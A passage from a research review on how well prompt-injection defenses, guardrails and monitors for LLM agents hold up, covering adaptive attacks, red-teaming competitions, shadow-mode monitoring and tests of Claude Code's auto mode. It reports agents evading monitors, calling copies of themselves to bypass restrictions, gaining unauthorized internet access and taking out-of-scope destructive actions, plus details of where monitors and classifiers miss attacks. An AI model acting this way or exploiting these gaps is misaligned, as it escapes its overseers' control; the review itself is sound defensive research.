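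Some of the fall from near-perfect scores also reflects a change of model. Nasr and colleagues mention success rates as low as 1% for fixed attacks against the two defenses that change the prompt. The 1% comes from Spotlighting on a Llama model that Meta had trained to resist injections, and the rate on that model was only 5% without Spotlighting. On Gemini, Spotlighting made almost no difference even to the fixed attack.

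The study excluded CaMeL and similar designs, which plan their actions before reading untrusted data, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen cases. Its "none of the 12" result therefore applies to defenses that recognize or discourage malicious text, not to those that restrict what such text can influence. The reason for the exclusion is sound, but five of the study's authors also helped design CaMeL, so independent tests of these designs are especially valuable.

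Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result several months earlier in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They attacked eight defenses on 100 cases from InjecAgent, and every adaptive attack succeeded more than 50% of the time. One detector caught 61% of the original attacks but only 1% of the adaptive ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

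This test gave the attacker full access to the internals of both the agent and the defense. The agents were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and sometimes failed to produce a usable answer. The test shows that all eight defenses can fail, but it is weak evidence about how often a large commercial model would fail behind them. Zhan and colleagues didn't measure the defenses' effect on ordinary tasks.

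### Attacks with smaller budgets

AutoDojo, which Ma and colleagues released in June 2026, has a much weaker attacker. The attacker doesn't know which defense is in place and learns only how many times each injection succeeded. An LLM uses these counts to guess why earlier injections failed and then writes a new one. Each injection has to work across several user requests, because a real attacker wouldn't know what the user will ask.

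Even this attacker succeeded considerably more often than the fixed attack against several of the ten defenses. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, success against PIGuard rose from 0.0% to 28.0%, and success against DataFilter, which removes suspected instructions from tool results, rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. Success against DRIFT, which restricts an agent to actions planned from the user's request, rose less, from 2.6% to 6.4%. CaMeL, the most effective of the ten, reduced benign utility the most on four of the five models.

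The attack success rate against PIGuard depends on both the agent and the attacker, so none of these figures is its true rate. The 28.0% rate fell to 4.6% when the agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Nasr and colleagues got 71% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt and had far more attempts.

Attack success also depended heavily on how much the user's request specified. When GPT-4o-mini ran behind PIGuard, attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time if the user had specified the whole task, and 54.2% if the user had left the choice of action to outside text, such as a to-do list on a web page. When outside text determines the action, an injection can pass as ordinary data, so a filter that looks for instructions has little to detect. A benchmark with mostly precise requests will overstate how well such filters work.

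Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested their own firewall with a three-stage attack in AgentDojo's chat environment. They first ran a standard fixed attack. Where that failed, they tried seven new templates that disguised the injection as harmless data. Where those also failed, they used an LLM attacker that had information about the defense and ten attempts to improve its attack.

| | Stage 1, fixed attack | Stage 2, new templates | Stage 3, adaptive attacker | Total success |
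|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

Most of PromptArmor's failures came from the second stage, which is still a fixed attack. This suggests that better templates could close part of the gap in public benchmarks without adaptive search. The Sanitizer did better, but its 30% total failure rate is further evidence against the abstract's claim of perfect security. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also write that the Sanitizer had a non-trivial failure rate only in the third stage, although it had already failed in 12.5% of cases in the second stage.

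MetaPI covers a broader range of tasks. Wang and colleagues took three benchmarks that other researchers had built to measure usefulness. They then used an LLM to find places where an attacker could plausibly write something. This produced 183 attacks, each of which the attacker could revise up to 12 times. The table gives results for a DeepSeek agent on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, and VitaBench, which simulates customer service.

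| Defense | Attack success, AppWorld | Benign utility, AppWorld | Attack success, VitaBench | Benign utility, VitaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 82.5% | 45.9% | 96.0% |
| Sandwiching | 20.8% | 73.6% | 24.7% | 88.8% |
| Spotlighting | 25.0% | 80.4% | 20.0% | 92.6% |
| DataSentinel | 41.7% | 77.1% | 43.5% | 92.5% |
| Melon | 35.4% | 65.1% | 25.9% | 88.5% |
| PromptArmor | 35.4% | 78.0% | 43.5% | 90.5% |
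| DRIFT | 22.9% | 70.5% | 18.8% | 83.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 33.7% | Incompatible | Incompatible |

Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the eight defenses they tested is both secure and useful. The eighth, Meta-SecAlign, is a trained model and not directly comparable. The conclusion fits the table, although Spotlighting more than halved attack success on VitaBench while lowering utility by only about three points. On the third benchmark, which uses a command line, Spotlighting reduced attack success only from 44.4% to 37.8%. It also failed 99% of the time in the search by Nasr and colleagues, which gives reason to doubt that its advantage here would hold against a stronger attacker.

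Small differences in the AppWorld columns mean little because that benchmark has only 51 attacks, so each one changes the result by about two percentage points. CaMeL's 0.0% also calls for caution because Wang and colleagues report problems delivering the attack text to it. Still, both their tests and AutoDojo show that CaMeL stops most injections and often stops the user's task too.

Attackers can also exhaust a guardrail's computing resources instead of deceiving it. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text that made LLM guardrails use 13 to 63 times as many tokens and slowed agents by a factor of up to 148.

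### What human attackers add

People can find attacks that automated methods miss. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls but didn't know whether a defense was present. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

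This comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and a single success counted for the whole group. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of the three succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search. A single red-teamer hired by a company is therefore unlikely to match the group's combined results.

The share of submissions that succeed is a poor measure of a defense in such a competition. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 23.8% succeeded with the Prompt Guard detector. The rate was probably higher with the detector because different people attacked the two versions, or because people used what they had learned on one to attack the other. The detector itself is unlikely to have helped them.

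In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) used a better measure, the share of teams that eventually broke each defense. The 839 participants in their competition sent emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send an unauthorized email. They knew which defenses were running and how they worked. Fewer than 1% of about 371,000 submissions in the first phase succeeded, but attackers were much more successful when measured by the share of teams. The table's first column covers a task in which the unauthorized email also had to reveal a figure from another message, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The second column averages over all tasks in the first phase.

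| Defense | Teams that broke it | Average submissions before a team's first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | Not given |
| TaskTracker (examines the model's internal activity) | 44.0% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 |
| All combined | 16.6% | Not given |

The second column includes only teams that succeeded, and the numbers vary enormously between teams. It still provides information that a success rate can't, because needing 500 attempts may deter a person but not a program.

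The assistant called the email tool for about 19% of the emails that a detector caught, but for only 4% of those that got through. Wording subtle enough to pass a filter is apparently less likely to persuade the agent. This is a good reason to combine a detector with a model that resists injections, even if neither is strong alone.

In the second phase, Abdelnabi and colleagues strengthened the defenses, and nobody broke the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. Nasr and colleagues' attacks still succeeded against combined guardrails, but the attackers in the two studies had different advantages. LLMail-Inject's participants couldn't see what the assistant wrote, and the organizers kept the exact name of the email tool secret. The second phase also attracted fewer submissions, about 91,000. Because the organizers changed several defenses at once, the results don't show which change made the difference.

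Human-written attacks remain useful after a competition ends. On earlier benchmarks, attacks against Meta-SecAlign succeeded less than 5% of the time, but 32% of the attacks from the LLMail-Inject competition succeeded against it with no further tuning. Replaying attacks like this is still a static test, though a much harder one than using a handful of templates.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that also required concealment. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so participants weren't running out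 of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues tested models rather than added mechanisms. They call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, which is too reassuring. Participants did have unusual advantages, such as seeing the whole conversation before writing an injection. But the rates are averages over everyone who tried, and a few skilled people contributed a disproportionate share of the successes, so an expert's success rate could be well above the average.

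Competitions can also separate the attackers from the judges. AI companies helped sponsor the 2025 challenge described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), but the British and American government AI safety institutes coordinated the judging.

### Are these attackers realistic?

Few real attackers get 800 tries with a detector's confidence score after each one. Nasr and colleagues accept this because they wanted to test whether anyone could break a defense, not how hard it would be. They also say that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. A high adaptive success rate therefore doesn't mean that most attacks on a deployed agent will succeed.

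The objection is weaker than it appears because successful searches were usually short. Nasr and colleagues found that the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110 across the defenses and models they tested, excluding failed searches. AutoDojo's attacker needed no confidence scores and only six revisions. An attacker can also buy access to a commercial agent and privately test wordings on their own account.

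Attackers gain much less from practicing on a different system. Jain and colleagues replayed each successful attack three times, and 67.2% of the trials worked against the original model but only 11.8% against the other two. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that injections optimized on small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5. An agent that only a company's own staff can use may therefore face weaker attackers than a public product. For such an agent, the number of attempts before the first success is more informative than the final success rate.

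### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack may show only that the attack was weak. Hofer and colleagues tried two automated methods on the same 80 AgentDojo cases. Against a small Qwen model, a gradient method succeeded in 24.1% of cases and a search method in 45.2%. Testing with only the gradient method would have understated the attack success rate by almost half. The choice of attacker model also matters, because some models refuse to write injections. Wang and colleagues found that a GPT attacker had a success rate of 29% on AppWorld, compared with at least 50% for DeepSeek, Kimi and Claude models.

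Nasr and colleagues conclude that no experiment can prove a defense robust. An experiment can at most show that a serious attempt failed to break it. Some failed attacks are still more informative than others. If an attack fails against one defense but beats the undefended agent and several other defenses, a generally weak attack is unlikely to be the reason. AutoDojo succeeded in 52.4% of cases against undefended GPT-4o-mini, so its low success rates against DRIFT and CaMeL are some evidence of robustness. The adaptive test of Progent described earlier is weaker evidence, because its authors suspected that disguising the attack had also made it less effective.

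Authors may also attack their own work too gently, since they have an obvious reason to stop early. The 13 defenses broken in 2020 show that an author's adaptive test can miss serious faults. The firewall study may be another example, since its adaptive attacker had only ten attempts, while Nasr and colleagues allowed 800 queries. But some authors do publish unfavorable results about their own work. AutoDojo shares two authors with PIGuard, which had the most striking failure in the benchmark. The text classifier that did worst in LLMail-Inject is a Microsoft product that a largely Microsoft team chose to test.

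Outside attackers have an incentive to break a defense, because a successful attack makes a better paper than a failed one. Nasr and colleagues picked the most promising attack for each defense, and they caution that the resulting attack success rates don't allow a fair comparison between defenses. Their approach is suited to finding out whether a defense can fail, but a buyer choosing between two guardrails needs both tested with the same attacker, budget and tasks.

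## Evidence from deployed systems

Developers who deploy a mechanism on a live system can observe how it handles real requests, real tools and the mistakes agents make when no one is attacking them. But unlike a benchmark, a live system does not come with labels showing which actions are dangerous. A guardrail's log contains only the guardrail's own verdicts.

### Blocks, misses and harm

Users can easily notice when a safety mechanism blocks a harmless action, because the agent fails to do something they wanted. When the mechanism allows a dangerous action, the log entry looks just like the entry for a harmless one. The developer finds out only if someone notices the damage and traces it to the agent, and the victim of a data leak may never notice. Reviewers can check the blocked actions by hand to measure what share of the blocks were justified, but this gives them no information about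 the dangerous actions that got through. To find those, they also have to check a sample of the allowed actions, and when dangerous actions are rare, they spend nearly all of that time reading harmless ones.

The number of actions a safety mechanism blocks is a poor measure of the harm it prevents. Some blocks are mistakes. Others stop an action that would have done no damage, such as deleting a folder nobody needed, or that a later safeguard would have caught. An agent that retries a blocked command five times adds five blocks to the count, and these prevent no harm if it then reaches the same result another way.

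Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, reports typical counts from a script that inspects each shell command before it runs. The script is used in a repository where several coding agents edit Aliabadi's job applications, language notes and deadlines. In 74 recorded sessions, it blocked 13 of 19 commands that would have deleted whole folders, and all four attempts to overwrite the repository's shared history. Because the transcripts held personal data, Aliabadi extracted only the counts. These don't show whether the 13 blocked deletions would have destroyed anything valuable, or whether the six that ran did, so 13 of 19 is not a detection rate. The script also blocked a harmless edit that quoted a forbidden command, and its pattern for one destructive command missed some ways of writing it.

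Persona Guardrail keeps Uber's customer-facing agents to their intended job. Pal and colleagues track how often it blocks requests to each agent, but treat a change only as a reason to investigate, because a rise could mean an attack or a new product feature that the guardrail doesn't recognize. The guardrail also rejects 2.1% of production prompts for being too long, without judging their content, so a raw count of rejections would include those.

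To estimate error rates, Pal and colleagues have a stronger LLM judge unlabeled interactions without seeing the guardrail's decision. Independent reviewers then settle the cases where the judge and the guardrail disagree. They also review a sample of the cases where the two agree, which can expose harmful requests that both models allowed. In production, the estimated rates are below 1% for wrongly blocked interactions and below 2% for wrongly allowed ones. The second rate is lower than the 4.7% on the researchers' own benchmark, but they don't report how many forbidden requests the reviewers found. Readers therefore can't tell how precise the estimate is, or whether real customers send easier requests.

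### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a safety mechanism flags actions but doesn't block them, so developers can measure false alarms on real work without disrupting it. They can also compare a new mechanism with an old one on the same calls. Because the flagged actions go ahead, developers can check whether damage followed. As with recorded traces, they can't learn how an agent would have reacted to a block.

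Zhang and Jiang ran their layered guardrail in shadow mode for more than 11 days, alongside the rules that already protected a live multi-agent system. The guardrail and the rules agreed on 99.47% of 30,204 calls. If nearly all calls are harmless, this is weak evidence, because a guardrail that blocked nothing would also agree with the rules on almost every call. The guardrail flagged 157 calls that the rules had allowed and that Zhang and Jiang count as correct detections, and four that they count as false alarms. In most of the 157, an agent had read something and then sent it to a recipient outside the owner's circle of trust.

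Zhang, who had developed the guardrail, checked only a sample of the 157 and knew the guardrail's verdict on each, which the paper acknowledges could have biased the review. The agreement rate implies that these 161 calls were essentially all the disagreements, so the new guardrail allowed almost nothing that the old rules blocked. That is good reason to think replacing the old rules was safe. But the paper reports no review of the calls that both systems allowed. Many of those could have been harmful, since the same guardrail missed most of the injections in AgentDojo.

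All 157 calls went ahead because the old rules allowed them. If Zhang's judgment was right, agents sent information to the wrong recipient dozens of times in under two weeks, but the paper doesn't report whether anyone suffered a loss. Following up those calls would have provided evidence about harm as well as detection.

### What silence shows

In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) took precautions against biased review. Wu's monitor searches an LLM system's daily digests and analyses for internal errors that the system has turned into plausible content. In one earlier incident, the system received an error page and wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis." Five fixed rules check each text, and an LLM judge examines whatever they flag.

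Before reading the shadow-mode data, Wu wrote down the conditions for letting the monitor's verdicts lower quality scores and alert people. The monitor had to have no unfixed recurring false alarms, have either a confirmed detection or a period without alarms, and cost almost nothing on quiet days. This practice, called preregistration, stops researchers from choosing criteria that suit the results.

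On its first live run, the monitor misclassified a star-rating field repeated across about ten sources as filler text. Wu fixed the rule that day. Shadow mode was worthwhile because the false alarm would otherwise have recurred daily. The registered shadow period then began, and the monitor raised no alarms during its 26 days or the next 12 days of enforcement.

Wu's monitor raised no alarms in use. There may have been no errors to detect, or the monitor may have missed them. Wu's offline tests are consistent with both explanations, since the rules caught all six known errors but none of four new kinds. Wu also suspects that defenses added after the earlier incidents had made such errors rarer. Because there were no alarms to assess, the paper reports the monitor's precision in use as undefined, which is more honest than reporting it as 100%.

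A monitor may also be quiet because it is broken. Wu lists ten silent failures in the monitor. For example, the setting that was supposed to turn on enforcement wasn't connected to anything, although Wu discovered this before relying on it. Another fault was discovered only in late September, after the study had ended: when a source produced several reports in a day, the monitor read only the last one. This fault had been there from the start, so some of the text went unread during both quiet periods. Planting a harmless test case in the live system every day would help show whether a quiet monitor is working.

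The monitor also missed real errors while it was silent. In August, a person reading a routine report noticed that the system had invented one source's credibility label and inflated another. Wu added a sixth rule the same day. Larger organizations overlook such gaps too. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap that it hadn't noticed, and this changed its assessment of some chemical and biological risks.

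### Before-and-after comparisons and randomized rollouts

The simplest test of whether a mechanism reduces harm is to count incidents before and after installing it. This can show that incidents fell, but not that the mechanism caused the fall. Developers often add a guardrail after an unusually bad month, when the number of incidents would probably have fallen anyway. They may also change the model, the tools or the tasks around the same time.

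Aliabadi's study shows that a fix can get credit for preventing a failure that would not have recurred anyway. Aliabadi chose five past failures and rebuilt the repository as it stood just before each fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then attempted each original task three times with the fix and three times without it. It declined one of the five tasks in every run. In three of the other four, the failure never happened, even without the fix, though someone who only counted incidents might have credited all four fixes. Only the failure to update counts in the documentation came back, in all three runs without an automated check and in neither of the two completed runs with one.

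Three runs per condition can't establish that a failure has disappeared. The original incidents also involved different models, and the reconstructed tasks may have lacked whatever triggered the incidents. One of the fixes was a guard against a destructive reset command, but the agents never attempted that command in the replay, so the guard wasn't tested.

In a randomized rollout, developers turn the mechanism on for a randomly chosen half of users or sessions and compare the harm in the two halves. Model upgrades and changes in workload affect both halves equally, so this is the strongest design for testing whether a mechanism reduces harm in use. Developers should randomize whole sessions or users rather than single actions, because a refusal changes what the agent does next. If agents share files, developers may need to randomize whole teams, since an unprotected agent can delete a protected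 agent's work. They also need a measure of harm that doesn't come from the mechanism's own log, because that log would be empty for the unprotected half.

Pal and colleagues already have much of what a randomized trial needs. They run each new policy in shadow mode, enforce it on a limited scale and restore the old policy if the results get worse. They could randomize which customers get the new policy first, but the error rates they report don't come from such a comparison. Zhang and Jiang report only that they observed no regressions after their guardrail took over. A trial large enough to detect a drop in rare disasters may be impractical, but needless blocks and unfinished tasks are common enough to compare.

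### Incident logs and searches of old sessions

An incident log records the failures that people found, whether or not the mechanism caught them, so it can reveal misses and show developers what a mechanism should cover. It can't provide a reliable failure rate, because the number of recorded incidents depends on how hard people look. Aliabadi's log contains 118 failures, nearly all from a six-week period. Of these, 48 concern outdated documentation, but 35 of those came from two audits on a single day. Only six of the 118 were destructive or risky actions.

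Aliabadi also recorded whether each kind of failure recurred after its fix. It recurred in 39 cases and did not recur for at least a week in eight. The other 71 cases were unclear, mostly because less than a week had passed since the fix. Even a carefully kept log may provide little evidence of whether a safeguard works if the study ends soon after the safeguard is introduced.

Companies can search stored sessions for problems instead of waiting for reports. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. To save time, Anthropic had used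 an AI agent to decide which transcripts to scan, and the agent left out a set in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic found that set, which contained the fourth case, while preparing files for METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI systems.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known cases and no others as serious. Finding the known cases is a useful check on whether the search misses incidents, but there were only four, all from evaluations built by the same partner, so it might still have missed a different kind of incident. The models in these evaluations also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, so the cases don't show how well those safeguards work.

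### Reviewing flagged sessions at OpenAI

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most powerful model at the time. The monitor read everything the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning, and sent the more serious cases to people.

Reviewing flagged sessions can show that a behavior occurs in real work. OpenAI found agents that disguised commands to evade monitors, called other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions and tried to upload files to the public internet. It had not detected any sabotage or scheming.

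OpenAI also compared the monitor's flags with employee reports. The monitor had flagged everything employees reported, as well as other cases. Because the reports came from a separate source, they are better evidence about what the monitor misses than a review of its flags alone. However, employees tend to notice conspicuous behavior, which is probably also the easiest kind for a monitor to detect. Neither source is likely to catch an agent that hides its behavior well, so finding no scheming is only weak evidence that there was none.

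### What outside access adds

Outsiders can check what a company's figures refer to. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring. They could read the company's code, the monitor's prompts and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They found a number of new vulnerabilities.

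Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives METR's estimate that monitoring covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's figure of 99.9%, which was for coding traffic in March. METR's estimate was for agent traffic up to July 21, when OpenAI was already expanding the system. But anyone who took 99.9% to mean nearly all of OpenAI's agents would have been misled. OpenAI says it has since fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

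Outsiders may also see evidence that a company leaves out of its public account. Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which has a detailed appendix on monitoring the company's own use of its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards. Because of examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

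A company may have good reason to withhold examples of its monitor's failures, since they could help someone evade it. But if the company publishes only the successes, the public record will be too favorable, and readers will have no way to correct for that. An outside reviewer who sees the withheld evidence can at least report whether it supports the company's claims.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's report, so they could judge its evidence but not test the monitoring itself. Anthropic could also redact their review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions, but under those terms the public might never learn of a blocked review. METR had more access and better terms for its later assessment of a different risk, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could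 still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether any finding depended heavily on it.

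## Claude Code's auto mode, a mechanism tested in many ways

Most runtime mechanisms have only one or two kinds of evidence. Auto mode, in which a classifier approves or refuses Claude Code's actions in the user's place, has several: real traffic, synthetic attacks, an academic benchmark, a human attacker and a comparison of real sessions. In one test no attack succeeded, while in another auto mode let through four of every five unsafe actions. Most of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests, but a few claims conflict.

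### Which actions reach the classifier

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature on March 24 as a research preview. It became generally available in July, and in mid-August Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The product documentation, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, gives the order of the checks:

1. The user's own rules come first. A rule can allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt.
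2. Read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory go ahead without review, except for edits to a few protected locations.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.

Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one that approves every Python command. Narrower rules still apply, and Anthropic warns that they can let a destructive argument through without the classifier checking it. An optional setting suspends the narrower rules too, which closes most of this gap.

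The classifier is an LLM that works in two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same input and makes the final decision. In Anthropic's March tests, the second stage cut the share of harmless calls that were blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

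The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for an action, or tool results, so text from a hostile web page can't reach it directly. But some facts appear only in tool results. If the agent cancels a job by its number, for example, the classifier may be unable to identify the job's owner. When the separate injection detector flags a tool result, the agent still receives the result, along with a warning. After the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

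### The tests and their results

Anthropic published its own tests in March and August 2026, and some of the August tests involved outside companies. Three other results came from people with no stated link to Anthropic. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous requests. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes an attack by security researcher Johann Rehberger. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Code with two other products. In the table, a miss is a dangerous or unauthorized action that auto mode allowed.

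| Date (2026) | Tester | Funder | Material | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic | Anthropic | Employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | 0.4% false positive rate |
| March | Anthropic | Anthropic | Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% miss rate |
| March | Anthropic | Anthropic | Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% miss rate |
| April | Ji and colleagues | None named | AmPermBench | 253 actions in 128 tasks | 81.0% miss rate, or 70.3% for actions the classifier reviewed |
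| August | Anthropic, with a research vendor | Anthropic | Dangerous commands planted in approval prompts | 1,053 | Auto mode caught 89%, paid testers 13.6% |
| August | Anthropic | Anthropic | Flagged real sessions from May and June | Not given | Serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manual ones |
| August | Apollo Research | Not stated (joint pilot with Anthropic) | Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding traces | Not given | Miss rate fell from 12% to 7% |
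| August | Trajectory Labs | Anthropic | 72 indirect injection scenarios | 720 attempts per model | No successful attack on three Claude models |
| August | Rehberger | None named | Three variants of an attack on auto mode | 15 runs | 3, 3 and 4 successes in five runs each |
| November | Yang and colleagues | None named | AmPermBench tasks, newer product version | 24 out-of-scope and 52 authorized actions | 54% miss rate, 37% false positive rate |

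### Miss rates of 17% and 81%

Anthropic's 52 overeager actions came from employees' sessions. Each was included because the employee refused it or someone flagged it afterward, so the set contains only mistakes that somebody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

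Ji and colleagues chose hard cases. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work, such as canceling jobs on a shared cluster or deleting old files from cloud storage. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many objects they could match and how sensitive the environment was. In each simulated environment, they placed objects that the user could change next to very similar ones that belonged to someone else. Because of this, Ji and colleagues correctly say their miss rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

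The 81.0% also covers actions that the classifier never received. Of 142 unsafe actions, 51 were edits to files in the working directory, which auto mode allows without review. The classifier received the other 91 and allowed 64 of them, or 70.3%. The 81.0% therefore measures how well the whole product protects a user on these tasks, while the 70.3% measures only the classifier's judgment.

The simulation probably inflates the higher figure. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited the file that held the simulated environment's state. In the cloud storage tasks, 49 of the 78 misses happened this way. On a real storage service, editing a local file wouldn't delete anything. Leaving out the cloud storage tasks lowers the overall miss rate from 81% to 64% (37 of 58). The weakness still affects teams that manage servers through configuration files in a project folder. Anthropic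 exempts edits because users can review them through version control, but that doesn't help if a change takes effect before anyone reviews it.

Auto mode was also much more disruptive on AmPermBench than in real traffic. The classifier blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it reviewed (31.9%), compared with 0.4% of employees' calls. Most ordinary calls are routine, which lowers the employees' rate. Counting the reads and edits that skip review would lower it further, and Anthropic doesn't specify whether its 10,000 calls include them. On AmPermBench, the agent completed 42 of 128 tasks safely and correctly with auto mode and 38 with no checks. With one run per task, a difference of four could easily be chance.

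### Permission that the user never stated

In November, Yang and colleagues ran the AmPermBench tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They labeled actions with code instead of the LLM judge that Ji and colleagues had used. They then had each product judge the same recorded actions again, with and without a sentence stating the scope of the user's permission. One such sentence allowed the agent to delete only a particular user's files for a particular component in the development environment.

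| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate during the tasks | 54% (13 of 24) | 93% (78 of 84) | 80% (28 of 35) |
| False positive rate during the tasks | 37% (19 of 52) | 10% (12 of 116) | 31% (15 of 49) |
| Miss rate when judged again, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Miss rate when judged again, scope stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| False positive rate when judged again, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
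| False positive rate when judged again, scope stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

With the original requests, none of the three products blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorized ones. Yang and colleagues attributed most of the misses to a lack of information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool results.

This contradicts Ji and colleagues, who describe their labels as objective because the labels follow mechanically from the constraints in each request. But their published prompts support Yang and colleagues. The broadest requests refer to "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets without identifying the jobs' owners, yet canceling another user's job is still a violation in the answer key. A careful human reviewer who saw only the request might have approved the same action.

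However, Anthropic's own description suggests that auto mode should have blocked at least some of these actions. According to the March post, anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one of the post's examples, an agent is told "cancel my job" and picks the job with the closest name, which auto mode would block. Both AmPermBench studies found that auto mode allowed many guesses of this kind. This outside evidence conflicts with Anthropic's account of how auto mode handles vague requests, but the conflict doesn't concern the accuracy of the 17% figure.

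The two studies don't show whether the classifier improved between April and November. Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's classifier judge the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times with the original requests, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them (42% to 67%). That 25-point spread is larger than the 16-point difference between the miss rates from April (70.3%) and November (54%).

Stating the scope produced a large improvement, but Yang and colleagues derived each scope sentence from the answer key, so it was always complete and correct, and users would write vaguer ones. The sentence also changed the agents' own behavior. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs, and the share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%. On these tasks, telling the agent what it may touch helped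 more than improving the check on its actions.

An earlier benchmark, *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), found a similar effect. It gave coding agents harmless tasks and recorded any actions beyond what the user had authorized. Removing the statement of scope from the prompt raised Claude Code's rate of such actions from 0.0% to 17.1%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). The 17.1% figure measures the agent's actions, so its similarity to the classifier's 17% miss rate is a coincidence.

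Yang and colleagues also examined the decision to withhold tool results from the classifier by having nine models judge the recorded actions under a common procedure. When the user stated no scope, adding tool results didn't help, and the miss rate went from 58% to 62%. When the user stated a scope, adding them cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%, because the checker could then look up who owned each job. Anthropic had found that adding both tool results and the agent's messages made its classifier worse on overeager actions, which is compatible with the first result. Withholding tool results therefore seems to reduce accuracy mainly when users state the scope clearly. It may still be worthwhile as protection against injection, but Yang and colleagues did not test injections in the checkers' input.

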